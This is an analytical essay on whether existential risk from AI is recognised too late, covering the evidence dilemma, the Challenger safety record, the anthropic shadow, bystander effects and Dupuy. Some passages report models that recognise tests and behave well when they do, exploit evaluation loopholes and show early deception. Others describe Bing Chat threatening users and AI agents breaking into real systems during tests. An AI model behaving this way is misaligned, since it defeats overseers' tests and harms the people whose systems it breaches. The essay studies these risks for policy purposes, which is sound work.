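# Whether existential risk from AI is recognised only after it materialises, and the case for early action

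## The claim, its three versions and the dispute about timing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence carries such a risk. Many of them also claim that people will acknowledge the danger only once a system capable of causing such damage exists, when it may be too late to respond. They therefore ask for early action, meaning measures that governments and developers take before anyone has shown that the danger exists. Their critics point to present harms, meaning injuries that AI systems already cause to identifiable people, such as a wrongful arrest or a denied benefit. They think these harms should get priority, both in attention and in law.

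Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and most of the worry about existential risk concerns them or their successors. A warning shot is a limited AI incident that shows a larger danger is possible, whether or not anyone responds to it.

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow, because it would leave out some of the worst outcomes that analysts worry about.

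Bostrom also counted the first atomic test as an existential risk. Some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible. On his account, a risk exists whenever people must assign the outcome some probability given what they know. Some early action will therefore turn out to have guarded against outcomes that could never have happened.

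### Three versions of the claim

The claim that recognition comes too late can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

The logical version is that nobody can learn from an extinction. Bostrom concluded from this that the ordinary way of handling hazards, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time, is unworkable here. *Existential risk*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, makes the same point about learning. The claim is true by definition, so no observation could refute it, but it rules out only learning from the catastrophe itself and leaves open how much people can learn beforehand. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that smaller meteor impacts help to estimate the odds of a species-destroying one, though he saw no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks. An opponent could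 refute the further step from "no one can learn afterwards" to "no one can learn in advance" by finding one kind of minor AI accident from which researchers can reliably learn something about the major kind. The logical version also fits extinction better than it fits a permanent loss of prospects, because survivors of such a loss might recognise what had happened but be unable to undo it.

The evidential version is a bolder, empirical claim that proof of a system's danger arrives only once the system exists. Until then, the only evidence is theory, extrapolation and the behaviour of weaker models. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, makes a careful form of this claim about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain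 it. The report warns that waiting until this risk becomes clear "would not necessarily leave enough time" for the technical work and institution-building it would require. This warning applies if AI progress is extremely rapid and "deceptive alignment" is common, meaning that systems appear to share their developers' goals while holding others.

The evidential version would be false if weaker models showed the dangerous traits of stronger ones well ahead of time, in tests that people could trust. This is partly plausible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks), argues that capability does not usually jump when the inputs to AI development grow steadily, so developers can put off work on some risks until they have evidence about the relevant capability. For severe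 harms, however, the paper rejects waiting until the evidence is conclusive.

Some early evidence now exists, contrary to the strict evidential version. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, remarked at the launch of its 2026 edition that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". In the interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that empirical evidence had begun to appear, including early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation. But this awareness makes tests less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the 2026 edition that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. The evidential version probably survives in a weaker form, in which suggestive evidence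 comes early but conclusive evidence may not.

In the social version, usable evidence is available earlier, but the people who could act on it do not acknowledge it until someone gets hurt. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, had this in mind when she responded to news that AI executives were planning for the political aftermath of a major incident. She wrote that "it shouldn't take a catastrophe for Washington to regulate AI companies" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*).

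The social version is more defensible as a claim about governments and companies than about the public, much of which already seems to acknowledge the risk. In a June 2026 survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, cited by Common Dreams, 63% of Americans said they would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated. The question forced a choice between two extremes, so it is a poor guide to what people want, but the result suggests that many people worry before anyone has been killed. For governments, a counterexample would be one that imposed binding rules on developers because of test results alone, before anyone was hurt. Weaker counterevidence comes from companies that released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had been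 hurt, but the safeguards were voluntary and the companies could drop them. The social version would also be wrong if people were hurt and governments still did nothing.

Better tests would be very valuable if the evidential version is right, but if the social version is right, they may produce findings that nobody acts on.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. Acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", according to their summary, and their introduction adds that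 such interventions could be "ineffective or even harmful".

That is a stronger criticism of early action than the 2025 edition made. That edition, as quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), said that pre-emptive measures on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". An unnecessary rule wastes effort, but an entrenched one stays in force after its rationale has gone, and a harmful one leaves people worse off than no rule at all. Bengio and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve performance by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count.

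Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to two conditions. The first is scientific, in that researchers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular output or predict from tests before release how it will behave afterwards. The second is unequal access to information, since developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose and how their models did in internal evaluations, and outsiders often do not. Bengio and colleagues add that commercial pressure and slow institutions cause difficulties "that persist even when evidence is available". This is close to the social version of the claim, stated in terms of institutions, and it implies that resolving the dilemma would not by itself produce a response.

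The dilemma is more acute for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, partly because they considered the dilemma most acute where understanding is weakest. This left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Someone whose main concern is wrongful arrest could fairly reply that the dilemma does not excuse inaction there, because the injury has already happened.

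Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect certain risks systematically, and that similar appeals to evidence were used to delay action in the tobacco and fossil fuel debates. They propose making the search for evidence the first aim of regulation, and list 15 regulatory goals for doing so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends public transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. Such measures do comparatively little harm if the danger proves unreal, which eases the dilemma considerably. But they cannot remove it if the strict evidential version of the claim is true, because there would then be no decisive evidence to find.

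### How the dispute took shape

For years, serious critics of AI policy objected that it was premature. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as telling the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". The paper answers that policy can matter most in a technology's early stages. In 2023, Hassabis signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

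The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the warning on 30 May 2023, two months after an open letter had asked for a pause in AI development. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement contains no evidence and proposes no measures. In the accompanying text, the Center explained that people found such concerns difficult to voice, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. By that standard the statement worked quickly, since less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General,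 António Guterres, cited the experts' warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

Suspicion followed just as quickly. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A more lasting objection, the distraction claim, is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. The statement's organisers had tried to pre-empt this objection in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where they called it crucial to address the negative impacts that people around the world already felt. That was easy to say, but critics were asking where attention and money would go, and they still are. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid,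 annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong and that working there makes them less reliable as commentators.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that new warnings from inside the industry then revived the old debate, and that some observers blamed people who had disabled guardrails. It found no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, where Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued for holding developers liable for the damage their agents cause. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and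 Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). By November, a Democratic and a Republican senator were jointly urging the White House to act on AI-enabled cyber threats (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). Many politicians had by then acknowledged a danger, but they had not settled what to do about it or whether it was the danger that the 2023 signatories meant.

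### The camps

People at one end think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would be a catastrophe. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long held this view, argues for it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Others, including Bengio, want frontier development to slow down so that safeguards can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slower pace, while his company continues to build frontier models.

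People resist talk of extinction for different reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and sees the greatest danger in centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate what people read and learn. Some sceptics described by TVW fear rules that favour the largest companies. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, one of several experts WIRED questioned, complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her example, the use of AI in operating nuclear systems, is itself a serious danger. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions numerical odds of catastrophe and doubts that AI agents act on motives of their own, but accepts that the technology brings real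 risks that governments and developers must manage. President Trump puts winning the race with China first and has preferred voluntary arrangements with developers to an industry-wide mandate.

Fisher and Severini argue that much of this disagreement is philosophical. They divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They find that the two groups disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what course technological development follows. If they are right, another incident may change fewer minds than either side expects, because each group will interpret it according to what it already believes about technology.

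The camps also overlap a good deal. Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, complains that the use of AI to entrench monopolies or keep politicians in power gets too little attention. Conversely, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an institute best known for its work on voting rights and civil liberties, calls on the government to examine the systemic failures behind rogue agents and work towards meaningful regulation.

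## Why evidence of an unprecedented danger arrives late

Several causes could delay proof of an AI catastrophe until it is too late to act on it. Some apply to any rare accident and others only to AI, and they vary in strength.

### A clean record proves little

NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He thought, based on the history of other rockets, that a mature solid-fuel rocket might fail once in 50 flights. Each shuttle had two, so the solid rockets alone would imply a failure rate of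 about 4% per flight.

If the true failure rate was 4%, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, so NASA could easily have seen a perfect record from a vehicle that dangerous. After 24 safe flights, NASA could rule out only failure rates above about 12% at the usual standard of 95% confidence, because at lower rates such a record would happen more than one time in twenty. The limit is the rate p for which (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05.

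The record also did little to settle the argument between engineers and managers. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening if the failure rate was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and was almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of about 1.3. Nearly all the information came from the loss of Challenger, which favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. The managers would have needed about 300,000 safe flights in a row to support their figure at 95% confidence.

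The true risk was probably higher than 4%. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) uses a NASA analysis that estimated the shuttle's past risks with the knowledge gained from both shuttle disasters. The analysis put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. Even at that rate, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 12% of the time. The paper estimates that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have predicted.

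Benjamin and colleagues found similar gaps between predicted and actual failure rates elsewhere, including in nuclear power. The first full risk study of commercial nuclear reactors predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world has had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, the first two within 4,000. The researchers blame interactions between parts that engineers had tested separately. Tests of the complete system could reveal such interactions, but they usually cost too much to repeat often enough.

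A safety record can also show no failures because people change what counts as one. America's aviation regulator treats a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. As Feynman recounts, the defenders of the shuttle's engines came to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. People use AI far more often than anyone flew the shuttle. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more, so a common kind of failure would show up quickly. But developers keep replacing their models, and a safety record is less informative once the system changes. Late in the shuttle programme, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the fuel tank, and by the hindsight estimate this unexpectedly raised the risk of losing a crew by about 80%. A bigger problem is that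 if today's systems cannot escape human control because they lack the ability, their good record is hardly a test of later systems that have it.

Engineers normally deal with unknown dangers by fixing each one after it has caused an accident. In the launch programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of losing a vehicle halved after about 40 flights. This works well for rockets, but only because a failed launch leaves people alive to build the next rocket.

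### What survivors can observe

Even a very long record would have another problem, because people can find traces of a past disaster only if someone survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore understate the risk of any catastrophe that could have wiped out humanity. The "shadow" covers the possible histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

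In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets in this position. An eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Judging by the inhabited planets alone, survivors would put the chance of an eruption at about 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

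If P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, survivors see a frequency of PQ / (1 − P + PQ). As Q approaches zero, the ratio of P to this frequency grows without limit. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They used this to challenge a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. Physicists had pointed out that natural cosmic rays, with far more energy than any collider can produce, have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them, but nobody would be around to notice if they had.

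In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but rejects the inference drawn from it. He points out that the factor gives the frequency survivors would see if the true chance were 50%, whereas survivors need to know how likely each possible chance is, given the frequency they have seen.

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, and people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. The chance of an eruption in each period could be 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Humanity is about 280 times more likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Among survivors, however, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times more likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. Taken together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. The survivors should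 roughly believe the frequency they see, because their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She could learn everything about Earth's history and would estimate the risk from the record in the ordinary way. He sees no reason for people on Earth to reach a different answer from the same facts. He admits that his full argument depends on a disputed view about how people should reason from facts about who and where they are. But his main criticism is convincing, because anyone who corrects for the anthropic shadow has to treat humanity's survival as a given and so ignores a large piece of evidence.

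The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters little for AI. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural hazards, and they noted that deep history is generally little help with man-made ones. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about volcanoes and asteroids but no evidence about superintelligent AI, which has never existed. Every estimate of the risk from such AI therefore fits the historical record equally well. This lack of precedent explains the missing evidence better than the anthropic shadow does.

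The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of an unprecedented risk "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They think policymakers should not act on speculative numbers. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and equally to anyone who claims to know that it is negligible.

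### Abrupt capabilities and unreliable tests

Pre-release tests could make up for the missing record if they showed what a new system would do. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why current tests cannot be trusted to do this. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and a model's performance in these tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use, a problem they call an "evaluation gap".

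Capabilities can appear suddenly even when the underlying technology improves steadily. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Someone who tested only the complete task would see almost no success and then a jump, which they could have anticipated by measuring the individual steps.

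This partly reconciles the warning about unpredictable capabilities with the view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that capability does not usually jump when the inputs to AI development grow steadily. Overall progress can be smooth while a particular dangerous ability arrives quickly. How much warning people get then depends on whether they know which steps to measure, and they probably won't know for a type of attack that nobody has thought of.

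The models being tested also change. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, for example by refining them for particular tasks. A test result may therefore describe a weaker system than the one people eventually use. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove their safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the models if evidence of danger turns up after release.

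The evaluation gap can cause false reassurance, but it can also cause false alarms, which are warnings that lead to action although the danger is not real. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. At the end of 2025, leading models could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long task. A model that scores well on biology questions might be little help to someone in a laboratory.

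Bengio and colleagues documented that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This is more worrying because it mainly causes false reassurance. Tests often look artificial, and a model with no plan to deceive may simply have learned to respond differently to artificial situations, which would mislead testers just as deliberate deception would.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmless model always passes a certain safety test and a dangerous one passes only 20% of the time. A pass then favours the harmless explanation by 5 to 1. Now suppose that the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It then passes 84% of the time, so a pass favours the harmless explanation by only about 1.2 to 1 and is nearly worthless as evidence. A failure would still show that the model is dangerous, because a harmless one never fails, so researchers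 can learn more from catching a model misbehaving than from not catching it.

### Who produces the evidence

The people best placed to find evidence of danger often have reasons not to look for it or publish it. This is one reason Casper and colleagues consider the available evidence about AI biased.

Casper and colleagues' first example is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes adopted deceptive or aggressive personas and threatened them. Nobody was hurt, since it was only a chatbot. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional decisions that led to them. Such a report could have helped other researchers, but it would have been bad publicity. Casper and colleagues say that before 2020, the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available. Developers have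 since become more selective about what they share.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a language model that insults a demographic group, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may still associate groups with different qualities in ways that are much harder to detect. Standardised tests are of limited help. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many tests for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could make a model look safer on such a test just by making it more capable.

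Casper and colleagues then discuss the technology industry's financial ties to AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. They also cite research which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some time worked for a big technology company or received funding from one. They are especially critical of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. The article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. A later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not list them.

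Some of these complaints are stronger than others. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check someone's argument, but it does not make the argument wrong. Incentives can also lead people to overstate the risks. Researchers who study catastrophic risks may find it easier to get attention and funding if the risks look large, and critics of the 2023 extinction statement suspected that AI companies benefit from making their products sound powerful. Casper and colleagues do not try to estimate how these pressures balance out. Selective disclosure seems the most serious problem, because outsiders can correct for a biased interpretation but not for a test result they have never seen. It is also the problem that Casper and colleagues' proposed disclosure rules could do most to fix.

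Hidden test results and subtle, hard-to-measure harms are at least as much of a problem for someone whom an algorithm has unfairly turned down for a job as for someone worried about existential risk. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because there was no massive evidence of it. They also quote Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who opposed a Californian AI bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction face much the same demand for proof, and often both lack access to the data.

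### Evidence that does come early

Disasters often do give some warning, as the shuttle did, and this limits the argument so far. The shuttle's record looked clean only if lost crews were the sole measure. Feynman argued that if the real failure rate was not tiny, flights would show "troubles, near failures, and possible actual failures" within a reasonable number of attempts, and they did. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in the solid rockets and eroded them on earlier flights. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation. NASA could not have predicted from these facts which flight would end in disaster, but they were enough to show that the estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong.

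Engineers can also learn from a system's predecessors. The American Delta rocket was based on an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. Delta's builders replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues found that by Delta's first flight, the builders had removed most of the unknown risks behind Thor's early failures. AI developers hope to do roughly the same by studying weaker models. This works to the extent that the new system fails in the same ways as the old one.

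For AI, measurements of capability are the most solid early evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In experiments, text written by AI could change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans. These results show, before any catastrophe, that systems are acquiring abilities that an attacker or an uncontrolled AI could use, though they don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

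Evidence about how models behave is harder to interpret. To demonstrate deception or sabotage in the laboratory, researchers usually place a model in a simulated environment with a goal, an obstacle and an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it does. Such studies can reveal a dangerous tendency while the model is still too weak to do much damage. For example, researchers noticed that models were getting better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them, in systems that Bengio and colleagues judged incapable of escaping human control.

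The obvious objection is that these situations are contrived. If researchers try hundreds of scenarios until a model does something alarming, they have shown that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common or would cause harm in real use. The venture capitalist Martin Casado complained, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, that discussion of AI's additional risks still relied on "research questions and hypotheticals". A percentage from a simulated office is not an estimate of how often AI agents will sabotage real offices, and reports of such studies often blur the difference.

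But contrived tests can also be falsely reassuring, even when their results are accurate. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA officials knew that hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this absurd, because the seals were not supposed to erode at all and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

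The same standard seems right for AI. A demonstration of deception deserves more weight if the behaviour appears in many settings, persists when the scenario becomes more realistic, and has a cause that researchers understand, and less if it disappears when someone rewords the instructions. The objection about artificial settings has also lost some force since July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins during tests. Those incidents show that a model's behaviour in a test can matter outside it, though they fell far short of an existential catastrophe and do not show that every simulated act of sabotage would carry over into real use.

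Evidence that would convince someone who began as a sceptic may still be missing. The best candidate would be a series of cases in which researchers measured a weaker model and correctly predicted how a stronger one would behave in real use. Each success would make it more reasonable to wait for results before acting. If the predictions kept failing, a good test result would offer little reassurance, just as the space shuttle's first 24 flights did not rule out the loss of Challenger on the 25th.

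## Why warnings go unheeded, and when they have been heeded

NASA officials knew about the eroded seals before Challenger's last flight and launched anyway, so timely evidence does not always change what people do. In the debate about AI, the best-known explanation comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he began by describing an experiment on students.

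### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley sat students in a room with a questionnaire and then let smoke in through a vent. 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even once it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

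The usual explanation for why warnings go unheeded is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays outwardly calm while checking how the others react. Everyone then mistakes the general calm for a sign that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire, so he considered an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He thought people still leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which means nobody will look foolish for leaving. In the AI debate, a "fire alarm" is any signal that makes a danger common knowledge in this way, so that reacting is no longer embarrassing.

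He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would be such a signal. There would be earlier signs, but people could always dispute them. Part of his case is that even inventors have misjudged how close they were to success. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Anyone outside the leading project would be even more surprised. People can also explain milestones away. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mostly that a machine could play chess well without anything like general intelligence.

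Yudkowsky also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant had worked out why. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that it was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He found the same vagueness in a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their aggregate answer was a 50% chance within 44 years. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, which is nearly the same thing, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed their estimate later, but a gap of 77 years still suggests a good deal of guessing.

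He offered a test for readers who give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do about them. If acting now then feels much easier, their hesitation came mostly from concern about what other people think.

### From smoke to AI

The bystander effect is well established, though smaller than the smoke experiment suggests. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous, and when the bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. Latané and Darley's figure of 10% comes from students who sat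 with such actors, so it is a poor guide to how people behave in normal company.

The bystander effect can almost disappear when the danger is obvious. The British Psychological Society described an experiment, also led by Fischer, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those who were alone helped, and 40% of those who had company. Fischer and colleagues favour the explanation that people recognise a dangerous emergency as real more quickly and clearly.

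Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the danger from AI staying ambiguous until it is too late. This is possible, because evidence about AI emerges slowly and is disputed, but his historical examples support the argument less than they seem to. He chose inventors who were too pessimistic, while experts evidently misjudge timing in both directions. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

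Embarrassment may not be the main cause either. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, points to an earlier study in which Darley and Latané found that people reacted less to an emergency if others knew about it, even when those others could not see their response. They had no reason to worry about looking foolish, and may have assumed that someone else would deal with it. In the smoke experiment, the students who stayed in the room told the researchers they had not thought there was a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two decided it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

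AI researchers also know more about AI than those students knew about smoke. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on how people respond to fires, mentions a study in which experts relied less on information from others than untrained participants. Perhaps AI researchers are likewise less easily reassured by other people's calm. But the review also covers cinema evacuations in which people who stayed seated kept others in their seats, and most people who make AI policy are not experts.

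Events since 2017 have partly tested Yudkowsky's predictions. He imagined that shortly before AGI arrived, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots now do this every day, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is, much as he expected. But he also expected people to stay nervous about voicing alarm, and they have become much less so. The heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, and US senators hold hearings on rogue AI. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle to action, strong federal rules should have followed. The White House still prefers voluntary arrangements, so the main obstacle must be something else.

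### Knowing without believing

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he presented in 2005, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that warnings go unheeded because "we do not believe what we know". He was thinking mainly of climate change and energy. He thought the facts were hardly in doubt any more, and that experts had informed one government after another in vain.

Dupuy's best example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When Germany declared war on France, he marvelled at how easily the idea had become real. Dupuy thinks that people generally see a catastrophe as possible only once it has happened. Governments then wait for it, as if only the event itself could justify expecting it. He also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", the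 idea that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist.

If Dupuy is right, more research will not help much, because uncertainty is mostly an excuse for not acting. He instead wants people to picture the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, repulsive and credible enough that they act to prevent it.

Dupuy's diagnosis fits AI less well than climate change. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming, so someone who hears them out and carries on as before may simply be unpersuaded. The diagnosis better fits people who say they expect serious danger but act as if they don't, such as executives who sign a statement about extinction and keep building the technology. But fear that a competitor will get ahead explains their behaviour at least as well. Dupuy also offers illustrations instead of measurements, and it is hard to see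 what would refute him, since almost any failure to act could count as evidence of disbelief.

Dupuy is more convincing when he argues that once people have prevented a catastrophe, it goes back to seeming impossible and their efforts look useless. Hans Jonas, a German philosopher on whom he draws, had made a similar point in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas argued that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so mocking them later because things did not turn out so badly would be deeply unjust, when having been wrong may be to their credit.

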